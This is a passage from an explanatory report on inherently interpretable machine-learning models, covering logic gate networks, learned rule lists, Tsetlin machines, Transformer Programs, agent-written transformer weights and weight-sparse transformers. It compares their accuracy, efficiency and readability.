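Under these conditions, gate networks do at least as well as dense ones. But ordinary networks don't have to work from coarse bits, and the dense networks here lack the convolution that ordinary image networks use. Rüttgers and colleagues compared a convolutional gate network with a small ordinary convolutional network and found that the gate network did better when the colours were coarse. Finer colours improved the ordinary network but not the gate network, perhaps because its random wires can't use the additional bits.

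The best published gate networks, from Petersen and colleagues in 2024, reach 99.35% accuracy on the digits and 86.29% on CIFAR-10, where ordinary networks have exceeded 95% for years. On CIFAR-100, Park and colleagues report 62.5%, about twice what Brändle and colleagues and An and colleagues obtained. This result is surprising because Park and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results are not unusually high, and it needs confirmation. Park and colleagues also state that gate networks still trail convolutional networks and transformers in accuracy, and that reaching the scale of large language models remains difficult.

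### Translating with gates

For a language model, every token in the vocabulary is a class, and the input is a sequence instead of a fixed-size image. In *Recurrent Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Bührer, Plesner and colleagues (2025) trained the first gate network for this kind of task. It translates English to German and was trained on WMT'14, a standard dataset of 4.5 million sentence pairs.

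The network is recurrent, meaning it reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward. A table converts each word into 1,024 numbers between 0 and 1, which training pushes towards 0 or 1. Layers of gates combine the current word with the previous memory to produce the new memory. After the last English word, the memory goes to a second set of gates, which produces the German words one by one. Each of the 16,000 words in the vocabulary has 30 output gates, and the word whose gates produce the most ones becomes the output.

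Bührer and colleagues compared it with three small ordinary models: a transformer, a simple recurrent network and a GRU, which is a recurrent network with better control over its memory. The BLEU score measures how closely the wording of a translation matches that of a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | BLEU | Words predicted correctly | Size without the word table |
|---|---|---|---|
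| Transformer | 5.98 | 35.3% | 11.9 million parameters |
| GRU | 5.41 | 34.2% | 4.9 million parameters |
| Gate network before rounding | 5.00 | 30.9% | 24.4 million parameters |
| Simple recurrent network | 4.59 | 29.6% | 4.4 million parameters |
| Gate network after rounding | 4.39 | 27.7% | 1.5 million gates |

The rounded circuit, the version someone would read or put on a chip, scored lowest. The differences are small, and useful translation systems score several times higher than all of these models. Rüttgers and colleagues say this network needs 20,000 times fewer logic operations than ordinary models with comparable performance. That is impressively efficient, but those ordinary models can barely translate.

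The experiments also had limits that matter for language models. All sentences had at most 16 words. In short trial runs, accuracy fell from 23% to 8% when the limit was raised to 64, though results varied widely between runs. Splitting words into pieces, as nearly all large language models do, cut accuracy to 11%. Larger vocabularies also lowered accuracy.

The gate network was clearly better than the other models at one task, a memory test in which they had to repeat a word they had read several steps earlier. With a delay of 12 words, the gate network was right 65% of the time, the GRU 28% and the simple recurrent network 2%. This may be because a gate can copy a bit any number of times without changing it.

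Each word enters this circuit as 1,024 learned bits, none of which has a label, so a reader would struggle to interpret even the inputs. The digit network's inputs are easier to interpret because each bit is a pixel.

### Is there a scaling law?

Language model developers plan new models using scaling laws, formulas that predict how loss will fall as model size, data and computing power grow. None of the studies above provides such a formula for gate networks, though Bührer and colleagues come closest. They trained translation networks of different sizes and found that accuracy on the training data rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of gates. The line was steeper than for simple recurrent networks and slightly less steep than for GRUs.

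This is encouraging, but the line describes accuracy on sentences the networks had already seen, and it doesn't account for the amount of data or computation. It also compares gates with parameters, which are different units. On images, the number of gates alone predicts little about accuracy. An and colleagues' randomly wired network with 1.8 million gates was less accurate than the one with 48,000. Researchers are still looking for a design that reliably improves as it grows, which a scaling law would require.

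### Chips and suitable tasks

Gate networks do best on hardware, where each learned gate can become a physical one. In *Silicon Aware Neural Networks*, Fieldhouse and Tang (2026) designed a chip for recognising handwritten digits, using an older 130-nanometre manufacturing process. In simulation, it classifies 41.8 million images per second with about 97% accuracy and uses 84 milliwatts, or 2 nanojoules per image. The paper's comparison table lists 0.35 nanojoules instead, which doesn't fit the power and speed given in the text. The same table lists a commercial low-power AI chip that is 99.6% accurate but uses 1.1 microjoules per image, about 550 times the 2-nanojoule figure. Nobody has manufactured Fieldhouse and Tang's chip yet, so its real power consumption is unknown.

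On this chip, an XOR gate takes up twice the area of a NAND gate. Fieldhouse and Tang therefore also added the expected area of all the gates to the training loss, to steer training toward small gates when the choice makes little difference to the answer. For a digit network, the average area per gate fell by 35%, while accuracy dropped from 98.0% to 97.7%. The same approach could favour readability, since each type of gate can be assigned any penalty. Someone could give XOR a high penalty because people find it hard to follow, or give copying a low one because a program can remove the copies later.

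Random wiring makes these networks harder to read, and it also complicated the chip's design. Six layers of 64,000 gates needed more connections than the manufacturing process could easily fit, so Fieldhouse and Tang used 18 layers of 4,000 gates instead.

Gate networks also run on FPGAs, chips that engineers can rewire after manufacture. Park and colleagues measured 23.6 nanoseconds per digit on one, with 97.3% accuracy. The circuit included the router and all the groups it chooses from. Petersen and colleagues' convolutional networks take less than 10 nanoseconds per CIFAR-10 photograph on a different FPGA.

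These strengths suit tasks with small inputs and few possible answers, where time or power is very limited. One example is sorting data on the sensor or battery-powered camera that collects it. Other researchers have used gate networks to compress images and remove noise or rain from them. A chip like Fieldhouse and Tang's can run only the network built into it, so it makes sense for a task that will stay the same for years. An FPGA can be loaded with a new circuit whenever someone retrains the network.

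## Learned rules and programs

Gate networks for images need thousands or millions of gates, partly because a single pixel carries little information. In a table of patient records, a few columns may be enough for a good prediction. Several architectures learn short lists of rules from such tables. Others process sequences of tokens and can be converted into programs.

### Learning thresholds, wires and gates

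Yue and Jha (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks*, adapted gate networks to tables. Their first layer turns numbers into bits by comparing them with thresholds, and training sets the thresholds. During training, each comparison is a smooth curve,

1 / (1 + exp(−s(x − b)))

where b is the threshold and s controls how steep the curve is, so gradient descent can adjust both. Afterwards it becomes a plain yes or no. Each numerical column begins with four or six thresholds. If one drifts outside the range of the data, its answer never changes and a program can delete it, so the network gradually drops columns it doesn't need.

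The middle layers are two-input gates. Training alternates between choosing the gates and choosing the wires, holding the other fixed each time. The last layer counts votes, as in other gate networks, but each gate can vote for more than one class. An algebra program then simplifies the finished formulas.

*Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* includes a small network of this kind that detects hepatitis C from blood tests. It uses four of the 12 available columns and reaches 93.6% accuracy. For one patient, "disease" won by 8 votes to 7, and these conditions produced its votes:

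- alkaline phosphatase (ALP) above 40.16 and above 40.62
- aspartate aminotransferase (AST) no higher than 55.70 and no higher than 55.09
- gamma-glutamyl transferase (GGT) no higher than 36.22

A reader can understand this in a minute and see a reason to question it. Doctors usually treat high AST and GGT as signs of liver damage, but here low values count towards disease. The network may have learned a quirk of its data, which cover only 615 people, or the conditions may make sense only in combination. A specialist could investigate this, which would be much harder with a dense network.

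### Accuracy on tables

Yue and Jha compared eight methods on 20 tables, most of them medical or commercial. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on each class, so a model can't score well by always predicting the most common class. Their networks had the best average rank, 2.3, followed by gate networks with fixed wiring at 3.9, random forests (collections of decision trees) at 4.0, and dense networks at 4.2. Their networks beat the dense ones on 13 tables and tied on one. They also needed far less computation. On a heart disease table, one prediction took about 1,300 gate operations, compared with 1.2 million for the dense network.

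The worst result was on the Letter table, where the task is to recognise 26 capital letters from 16 numbers describing each letter's shape. The logic network scored 69.1% and the dense network 94.7%. Decision trees and random forests did worse than the logic network, and Yue and Jha suspect the task doesn't suit rules.

The same approach can predict quantities, such as house prices. *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Tabular Regression* (Yue and Jha, 2025) replaces the votes with a weighted sum, in which each rule adds or subtracts a learned amount when it is true. The paper measures accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that does no better than always guessing the average. Over 15 tasks, the logic networks averaged 0.810, dense networks 0.808 and random forests 0.815. XGBoost, which adds up many decision trees, each trained to correct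 the errors of the earlier ones, did best at 0.852.

These logic networks needed 86 times fewer gate operations than dense networks, but on an ordinary processor they were only about three times as fast for single predictions. The weighted sum also makes them a little harder to read than a simple vote count would, because the reader has to add up decimals.

### A neural network as teacher

If logic networks sometimes fall short because they are hard to train, a better training signal might help. In distillation, a "student" network learns to match both the correct labels and the probabilities that a trained "teacher" network gives to each class. The teacher's probabilities add information about which wrong classes are plausible. The student doesn't need the teacher after training, so distillation doesn't make it harder to read.

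*Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* tests four versions of this on the same 20 tables, with dense networks as teachers. When the best version is picked separately for each table, distillation beats an ordinary logic network on 17 tables, ties on two and loses on one. This overstates the benefit, because the picks were made after seeing the test results. The version with the best average rank, which used the teacher only while learning the wires, won on 11 tables and lost on seven.

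The largest gain, 15.6 percentage points on a liver disease table, was measured against an unusually low baseline. The ordinary logic network scored 59.4% there, while Yue and Jha's scored 66.5% in 2024.

Even the best student was less accurate than its teacher on 16 of the 20 tables, though some of the teachers' scores look too high. One teacher scored 94.9% on a stroke table where Yue and Jha's dense network scored only 62.3%. About 95% of the people in that table never had a stroke, so a model that always predicted "no stroke" would get about 95% in ordinary accuracy but only 50% in balanced accuracy. The teachers' scores may therefore be ordinary accuracies. This can't explain the gap on Letter, where all 26 classes are about equally common. There the best student reached 75.5% and its teacher 97.0%, so distillation only slightly raised the highest accuracy the students could reach.

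Distillation may be more useful for saving time. On the Adult income data, it let the researchers skip the search for good training settings, which cut the total time from 13 hours to 3 and left accuracy almost unchanged.

### IF-THEN rules

Neural Logic Networks have one layer of ANDs followed by one layer of ORs, so the finished model is a list of IF-THEN rules, which is easier to follow than a network of gates. In *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025) give each rule a weight between −1 and 1 for every input. The weight's absolute value is the probability that the rule requires the input to be true, if the weight is positive, or false, if it is negative.

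Suppose a rule has the weights 0.8 for "ball", −0.65 for "green" and 0.15 for "heavy", where the negative weight means "not green". A green ball that is not heavy meets the first condition, which contributes a factor of 1. It fails the other two, which contribute 1 − 0.65 = 0.35 and 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. The rule's output is the product of the three factors, about 0.30. Rounding changes the weights to 1, −1 and 0, so the rule becomes "a ball that is not green" and its output for this ball is 0.

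The program takes the weights one at a time, tries both 0 and ±1, and keeps whichever gives the lower loss on the training data. It then deletes every condition whose removal does no harm. This is slow because each weight requires another pass through the data, but unlike rounding each weight to the nearest whole number, it accounts for how the choices affect each other.

For chronic kidney disease, Perreault and colleagues merged five trained networks and reduced the result to these rules:

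- IF albumin is not 0, haemoglobin is below 14.9 and packed cell volume is below 48.3, THEN disease.
- IF red blood cells are abnormal, haemoglobin is below 14.9 and packed cell volume is below 48.3, THEN disease.
- IF the patient has diabetes, THEN disease.
- IF red blood cells are abnormal, pus cells are normal, blood pressure is below 77.4, sodium is below 143 and packed cell volume is above 51.3, THEN disease.
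- OTHERWISE, no disease.

The rules classify all 400 patients correctly, but the researchers used those same patients to choose them. The rule about diabetes is wrong outside this dataset, since most people with diabetes don't have chronic kidney disease. Readers can see this without running the model. Perreault and colleagues present the rules as ideas for experts to investigate and don't claim they are exact.

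The table below compares their networks with the Rule-based Representation Learner (RRL), a similar design that ends with a weighted sum instead of ORs. The F1 score combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct. All numbers are averages over five test runs.

| Task | Neural Logic Network, F1 | Rules | RRL, F1 | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
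| Tic-tac-toe | 100% | 8 | 100% | 314 |
| Kidney disease | 98.1% | 7 | 98.9% | 35 |
| MONK's second problem | 79.2% | 19 | 95.3% | 101 |
| Adult income | 65.4% | 69 | 80.3% | 2,855 |
| Balance scale | 53.8% | 72 | 78.8% | 169 |

In the tic-tac-toe task, the model decides whether X has won. Perreault and colleagues' network found exactly the eight rules a person would write, for three rows, three columns and two diagonals. But in an earlier run, it replaced each diagonal rule with one under which X wins if that diagonal contains no O. Both sets of rules classified all the data correctly, so two people who trained the same model could get different explanations.

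MONK's second problem, the "exactly two of six attributes" task, is harder because these networks can't represent counts. They need a separate rule for each of the 15 pairs of attributes, and each rule must include all six attributes. The networks learned about half of these rules. On the Adult data, they averaged 69 rules of more than 22 conditions each, which made the rule sets very hard to read, and they were still much less accurate than RRL.

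### Tsetlin machines

Tsetlin machines, which Ole-Christoffer Granmo introduced in 2018, learn similar rules without gradient descent. Each rule, called a clause, joins some of the input bits and their negations with AND. For every bit and every negation, a counter called an automaton determines whether the clause includes it. If the counter runs from 1 to 200, for example, the clause might include the bit when the count is above 100. Training examples move the counters up or down, so a bit at 101 can drop out after one step down, while a bit at 190 needs 90.

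One kind of feedback makes clauses match common patterns in their class. Another adds conditions to clauses that matched an example they shouldn't have. Half of the clauses vote for the class and half vote against it.

For text, the inputs usually record which words are present. In 2023, Bhattarai, Granmo and colleagues used clauses to define words by their contexts, so the clauses for "coffee" might include "black", "cup" and "hot". Their representations did better than GloVe, a standard set of dense word vectors, on six text-classification tasks. But GloVe dates from 2014, and classifying text is much easier than generating it.

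### When a formula is clearer than rules

In the balance-scale task in the table above, the scale tips towards the side where weight times distance is larger. This is easy to read as a formula but not as a list of rules. Perreault and colleagues point out that a Neural Logic Network can't express it without listing all 625 possible cases.

Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, which Liu, Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024, are designed to learn formulas. Each connection applies a learned curve to its input instead of a single weight, and the units only add up the results. After training, a person can look at the curves and replace those that resemble familiar functions, such as squares or sines, with the functions themselves. Multiplication, for example, needs only addition and squares:

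w × d = ((w + d)² − w² − d²) / 2

These networks are a borderline case for this report because their values are continuous and they have no truth table to check. They are readable when a few connections have recognisable curves, but a network with thousands of irregular curves has no short formula. Replacing a curve with the nearest familiar function changes what the network computes, as rounding does in a gate network.

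### Transformers that become programs

Rules and formulas for tables take a fixed set of columns, but text is a sequence of varying length. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) restricts a small transformer so that software can translate the trained model into Python.

Each component of a Transformer Program writes its result to its own part of a token's vector, rather than adding it to the other components' results in the residual stream. Each part works like a named variable in code. The model begins with two variables for each token, one for the token itself and one for its position.

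Attention is also simpler than in an ordinary transformer, where each attention unit, or "head", takes a weighted average over many tokens. Here, each head has a table that matches every value of one variable to a single value of another. Some heads find the nearest matching token and copy one variable from it, which is called hard attention. Others count the matches. The MLP layers become lookup tables that map two variables to a new one.

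One of the tasks is to continue sequences such as "b3c4a3c". The letter "c" appeared earlier, followed by 4, so the answer is 4. The learned program has two heads:

1. At every position, the first head looks one position back and copies the token there. The token "4" now has a variable with the value "c".
2. At the final "c", the second head looks for a token whose new variable is also "c". It finds the "4" and copies it.

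The program was right on every test sequence. Elhage and colleagues had already found the same two-step mechanism in ordinary transformers, but they had to work it out from dense weights.

Training relaxes all these choices into mixtures, as in gate networks, and gradually sharpens them. The step that chooses an answer stays continuous. For each possible answer, the program looks up a learned decimal weight for each variable and adds up the weights.

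### How well the programs work

Friedman and colleagues tested seven small tasks with at most eight tokens, or 16 for the two bracket tasks. They measured the percentage of output tokens that were correct. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) repeated the tests and also measured how often the whole answer was correct. Both groups report the best model from many training runs.

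| Task | Tokens correct, Friedman and colleagues | Tokens correct, Lee and colleagues | Whole answers correct, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count how often each token occurs | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sort the tokens | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse the tokens | 99.8% | 99.96% | 99.8% |
| Check brackets, one type | 99.3% | 99.9% | 98.6% |
| Check brackets, two types | 99.1% | 99.4% | 95.8% |
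| Count tokens that are equally frequent | 98.4% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Rank tokens by frequency | 75.7% | 82.9% | 16.5% |

Lee and colleagues also tested addition of one- or two-digit numbers, which was even harder. The best program got 75.1% of the tokens right but only 2.7% of the answers. Better training examples and other changes raised the share of correct answers to 76.3%.

Longer sequences and larger vocabularies lowered accuracy much more for the programs than for ordinary transformers, and in the hardest setting the programs were over 50% behind. Friedman and colleagues mainly blame training, since it fails to find perfect programs of this kind that a person can write for many of the tasks.

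The learned programs also don't look like ones a person would write. A person can solve sorting with two layers of one head each, but the best learned program used three layers of eight heads. A smaller learned program took about 300 lines of Python. One of its heads looks for a 1 when filling the early positions and for a 4 when filling the later ones. If it finds a 1, it makes 1 more likely as the first or second output. This rule relies on where digits usually end up instead of sorting them, but enough such rules together were over 99% accurate.

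### Debugging a learned program

Lee and colleagues found a bug in one of the programs that had scored 100% on the counting task. Given seven 4s, it should output seven at every position, but it output six. The code showed that one head correctly counted seven, but the list of possible answers stopped at six because no training example had needed a seven.

The researchers added examples with larger counts and retrained the model five times. All five versions gave the right answer for all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven tokens. Supporters of readable models hope for this kind of result, in which someone finds a failure that the test set missed, reads its cause in the code, and uses it to fix the training.

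The program for ranking tokens by frequency was much harder to understand. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the right answer is 4, 3, 1, but the program gave 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the error in the second position. Without the count of 4s, "3" would have scored 15.9 and "4" would have scored 15.8. The count was correct, but its learned weights lowered the score for "3" by 8.6 and the score for "4" by only 1.4, so the program output "4".

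This explains the one mistake, but not how the program ranks tokens. The program has 96 attention heads and lookup tables and more than 2,000 lines of Python, and Lee and colleagues didn't recover its full algorithm. Even with added examples of ties and a better model, the program got the same input wrong, this time outputting 4, 1, 1. A person can read any line of such a program, but its decision depends on sums of decimal weights over dozens of variables, so it is hard to follow for much the same reason as a dense network.

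Rounding also caused problems. At one point in training, the relaxed model for addition got 90.5% of answers right, but the program extracted from it got only 14.2%.

### Weights written by an agent

If training can't find programs that people know how to write, someone could write the weights directly. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) used Claude models as coding agents to do this. The agent wrote Python code to set every weight in a small transformer, then tested the result and revised the code, usually 30 to 50 times. The researchers prohibited any kind of training and asked for weights that a person could understand.

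Claude Opus 5.5 solved all 13 algorithmic tasks, including multiplication, sorting and edit distance, with 100% accuracy on 2,000 new examples in each of two runs. It usually translated a known algorithm into the weights of a transformer. To find the greatest common divisor of A and B, the transformer repeatedly replaces them with |A − B| and the smaller of the two. Starting from 12 and 18, this gives 6 and 12, then 6 and 6, then 0 and 6, then 6 and 0, so the answer is 6. Each step uses three ReLU units, and the transformer repeats it 1,000 times, which is enough for three-digit numbers.

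The agent also made its models much smaller once they worked. The smallest perfectly accurate models had a median of 166 parameters with Opus 5.5, 41,600 with Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 100,000 with Claude Haiku 5.5.

Mehta and colleagues tested readability by asking Claude Opus 5.5 to describe each model in at most 200 words. A new session then rebuilt the model from the description alone. All the rebuilt algorithmic models were 100% accurate, but this is weak evidence, since Opus can solve these tasks without a description. Size is better evidence, because the rebuilt models had on average 1.7 times as many parameters as the originals, while models rebuilt without a description had about 2,000 times as many. The test measures whether another copy of Claude can understand the description, and a person might not be able to.

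Language tasks were harder because no known algorithm solves them. The agents clearly beat a baseline of always giving the most common answer on three tasks: classifying questions, judging whether a film review is positive, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They failed at recognising paraphrases, where Opus did worse than this baseline.

The film-review model adds up evidence from 1,515 handwritten word patterns, and counts a positive pattern as negative if a negation such as "not" comes before it. A reader can understand this design and check any single pattern. But a 200-word description can't list all 1,515, so a rebuilt model has to use newly written ones. On the language tasks, the rebuilt models' predictions had an average correlation of only 0.74 with the originals'.

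### Inputs without names

Doctors already know what a threshold on haemoglobin means, but a rule about the 57th reading from a heart monitor would mean little to them. Data of this kind has to be turned into meaningful variables before rules about it can be readable. *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Time-Series Classification* (Yue and Jha, 2025) therefore converts each series of readings into summary statistics, which become the inputs to a logic network. One of the paper's methods uses 22 statistics that other researchers had selected from about 7,700. The rules can be no clearer than the statistics they use, some of which take an expert to interpret.

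Words already have meanings, but there are too many to give each its own rule. Friedman and colleagues trained a Transformer Program with a 10,000-word vocabulary to find the names of people, places and organisations in news articles. The model learned to describe each word with four variables, each with 32 possible values. It achieved an F1 score of 76.1%, compared with 70.5% for an ordinary transformer of similar size.

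Some of the values are easy to name. One covers "Australia", "France", "Spain" and "England", and another includes "at" and "In", which make the next word more likely to be a place. But a third groups "during", "leader", "quoted", "manager" and "came", and has no obvious name. The Python code is equally exact in every case, but a reader can predict how the program will treat a new word only if the group makes sense.

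Mehta and colleagues had an agent write an 865-line program that predicts activity in the visual part of the brain from the picture a person is looking at. The program uses 14 kinds of computation with understandable purposes, such as measuring colour contrast or how sharply a contour bends, to turn the pixels into 9,996 numbers. An ordinary regression then fits a weight to each number, so a reader who understands all 14 kinds of computation still has thousands of weights to interpret.

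## Transformers with almost all weights set to zero

Transformer Programs replace much of the ordinary transformer with tables and named variables, and they quickly start to perform worse than ordinary transformers as tasks get harder. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, kept the ordinary layers but removed most of the connections inside them. In their small language models, built at OpenAI, as few as one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The values inside these models are still continuous, so the models have no truth tables, but a neuron with a few connections is much easier to trace than one with thousands.

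### Training with few weights

The models have nearly the same design as GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, and they learn to predict Python code. Most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 channels, each of which is one number in a token's vector. Each training step updates every weight as usual, then keeps only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero.

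A weight that has been set to zero can become nonzero again later in training. Suppose a matrix is limited to two nonzero weights, currently 0.30 and −0.12, and a third weight is at zero. If the next update moves the three to 0.31, −0.10 and 0.11, the third weight is kept and the second is set to zero, because the third now has the larger magnitude. Training therefore determines which connections exist as well as their strengths, as in gate networks that learn their wiring. The model starts out dense, and the number of nonzero weights allowed falls steadily during the first half of training.

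The program also limits activations, the values that neurons and attention channels produce for a particular token. It keeps the largest quarter at each point in the model and sets the rest to zero. One part of the model, a table of about four million numbers, stays dense. The table adjusts the score of every possible next token based on the current one. Gao and colleagues left it dense because each entry already has a simple meaning, and because the sparse weights then don't need to store common pairs of tokens.

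The zeros also give the residual stream fixed axes. Rotating the stream freely, as one can in a dense transformer, would turn most of the zeros into other numbers and break the limit on nonzero weights. That limit also discourages spreading one concept over many channels, since each extra channel needs its own weights.

### Finding the circuit for one task

A sparse model can still have millions of nonzero weights, too many to read one by one. Gao and colleagues therefore wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens in Python code. In one, the model has to close a string with the kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to decide from a file's name whether the code should open the file for reading or writing.

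For each task, a program searches for the smallest circuit that can perform it. The circuit's nodes are neurons, attention channels, and places where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. Its edges are the nonzero weights between nodes. The program gives every node a mask, an adjustable number between −1 and 1, and keeps the node if its mask is positive. Because this choice has no useful gradient, the program substitutes an approximate one, much like the straight-through estimators used for gate networks. It then adjusts the masks to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for every node it keeps.

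When the program removes a node, it fixes the node's output at its average over the training data (mean ablation). Later layers then receive a typical value that carries no information about the current input. The circuit must reach a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The search is sensitive to its settings, so the researchers ran it 256 times for each combination of model and task.

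At any given task loss, the circuits in a weight-sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. When the researchers removed only the circuit and left the rest of the model in place, performance on the task collapsed, so the model depends on the circuit's nodes.

### How the model closes a string

The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges and does the task almost perfectly. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to tokens that open a string. One is active for both single and double quotes, so it detects that a string has begun. The other leads to a positive signal for a double quote and a negative one for a single quote. An attention head in a later layer carries the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

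An attention head multiplies a "query" from the current token by a "key" from each token so far, and a softmax turns the products into shares of attention. The head then adds up the tokens' "values", weighted by these shares. In this circuit, the query is roughly constant, the key comes from the quote detector, and the value comes from the neuron that distinguishes the two types.

For example, suppose the product of query and key is 6 at the opening quote and 0 at each of 20 other tokens. Since exp(6) is about 403 and exp(0) is 1, the opening quote receives 403 / (403 + 20), or 95%, of the attention. If the opening quote's value is +1 and the other tokens' values are 0, the head outputs 0.95 and the model closes the string with a double quote. If the opening quote's value is −1 instead, the head outputs −0.95 and the model uses a single quote.

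The description simplifies the model slightly. When Gao and colleagues replaced the query with a constant throughout the training data, the loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. Explaining each circuit took about a day of one researcher's time, partly because leftover nodes that the search had missed had to be removed.

### Counting brackets and predicting a failure

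Another circuit decides whether a Python list should end with one closing bracket or two. An attention channel in layer 2 becomes active at every opening bracket. Its head attends about equally to all tokens, so it computes an average instead of a count:

depth signal ≈ opening brackets / tokens so far

A head in layer 4 turns this depth signal into a yes or no. Its softmax includes an extra constant, called an attention sink, that can draw attention away from the tokens. When the signal is weak, the sink takes nearly all the attention and the head outputs almost nothing. When the signal is strong, the attention goes to the tokens instead, and the head's output makes the model more likely to predict two closing brackets.

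Because the circuit averages over the context to count opening brackets, its signal weakens as the context grows. With ten tokens of context, one opening bracket gives a signal of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 would separate flat lists from nested ones. With 40 tokens, two opening brackets give only 0.05, and the circuit should treat the nested list as flat. Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict failures on long lists, then confirmed them in the complete, unpruned model. They also put unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list, which made the model close the list twice. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

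This is better evidence of readability than the circuit's small size. The researchers used their explanation to predict mistakes on new inputs, which a readable model should allow, and they checked the prediction on the whole model.

### The edges outside the circuit

Someone who reads a pruned circuit already knows which task it performs. The main components of the string-closing circuit are two neurons, a query-key channel and a value channel. The circuit uses only 9 of the 41 edges connecting these components to the rest of the model. The other 32 can affect what the components do in other kinds of code. Some, but not all, of the circuit's nodes kept a single meaning throughout the training data.

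A third circuit tracks whether a variable called "current" holds a set or a string. When the code first assigns the variable a value, one head copies the name "current" onto the token for that value. Later, a second head finds that token by the name and copies the type to the position where the model uses it. The Transformer Program that continued "b3c4a3c" used the same kind of two-step lookup.

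| Circuit | All edges touching the components in the explanation | Could someone trace it without knowing the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 41 | Probably |
| Tracking a variable's type | 100 | Perhaps not |
| Counting brackets | 283, plus 1,217 for parts left out of the explanation | Probably not |

The last column gives Gao and colleagues' own judgement. For bracket counting, they left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, and rescaled other parts to compensate for some of what was missing. They checked that the omitted channels mostly repeated or amplified earlier ones, but a reader starting from the weights wouldn't know this.

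Having to know the task in advance is a serious limitation for safety, because people also worry about behaviour no one has thought to turn into a task. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on leogao's (2025) forum post about the paper, asked how the method could scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the sparse models' computation remain uninterpreted.

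### Mixed meanings and in-between values

Sparse weights reduce superposition but don't eliminate it. In the circuits for harder tasks, a concept is often spread over several nodes that also have other functions. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful to a model, or that much wider models would avoid it.

They also tested how close the circuits are to discrete logic by allowing each node only two values. Many circuits still worked, but the results varied a lot. Models with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits, but these were generally harder to convert to two-valued nodes, so making a model sparser can also make it less discrete.

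Some nodes need more than two values because of what they represent. One bracket-counting node has three levels, for tokens outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list. A reader can understand these levels but can't predict the output from the label "bracket depth" alone, because the output also depends on how strong the signal is. This is why the model makes mistakes on long lists.

### Loss, circuit size and scale

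With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. Gao and colleagues improved this trade-off by widening the model, spreading the same number of nonzero weights over more neurons and channels. Predictions improved and circuits shrank. A wider model has more possible places for each nonzero weight and needs fewer of them per neuron.

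More training data, by contrast, improved the model's predictions but generally made the circuits larger. The researchers also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still lists this as an open problem, along with the large amount of compute needed for training.

### Why sparse models cost so much

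Weight-sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. Setting weights to zero saves no computation when a program treats the weight matrix as dense, because the program still does all the multiplications, about 1,000 for every useful one in the sparsest models.

Gao and colleagues explain in an appendix why graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most language models, can't easily skip the zeros. Most of a GPU's speed comes from its Tensor Cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on its Tensor Cores and only about 60 trillion on its other units. A block can measure 128 by 256. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero and the nonzero weights are scattered at random, a block that size contains about 33 of them, so almost no blocks are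 empty and can be skipped.

The slower units can handle nonzero weights one at a time, and the researchers found them faster than Tensor Cores when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero. Tensor Cores can also run up to twice as fast when every group of four weights has at least two zeros.

Training is also hard to speed up, because deciding which weights to keep requires calculating an update for every weight, including those at zero. This calculation is one of the three large matrix multiplications in each training step, so even if the other two took no time, training would be only about three times as fast. The optimizer stores running averages for all the weights too. Gao and colleagues think researchers could approximate some of this work or do it less often, but early attempts to shrink the running averages made training worse.

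The researchers expect sparse models to remain less efficient than dense ones even on chips designed for them. Such a chip would need extra wiring to bring scattered numbers to the right arithmetic units, while a dense chip can use that space for more arithmetic, so they think weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities. They would like to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and look for patterns that larger dense models share. The short post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, by one of the researchers, calls the need to train readable models from scratch "a downside of our approach" but accepts it because it makes the circuits so clean.

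### Bridges to dense models

Readable models might help to explain dense ones even if they can't replace them. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model and connected the two with "bridges". Before each attention or MLP layer, one part of a bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another translates them back. Each translation is a matrix multiplication, and the one into the sparse model also sets all but the largest results to zero.

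The training has three goals besides predicting code:

- The translated activations should match the real ones.
- If the dense model processes the first layers and the sparse model finishes the job, the final predictions should match the dense model's.
- The same should be true if the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes.

Two models with eight attention and MLP layers each can be mixed in 256 ways by choosing which model handles each layer. The training covers only mixtures that switch once from one model to the other, so it doesn't guarantee that the other mixtures will work.

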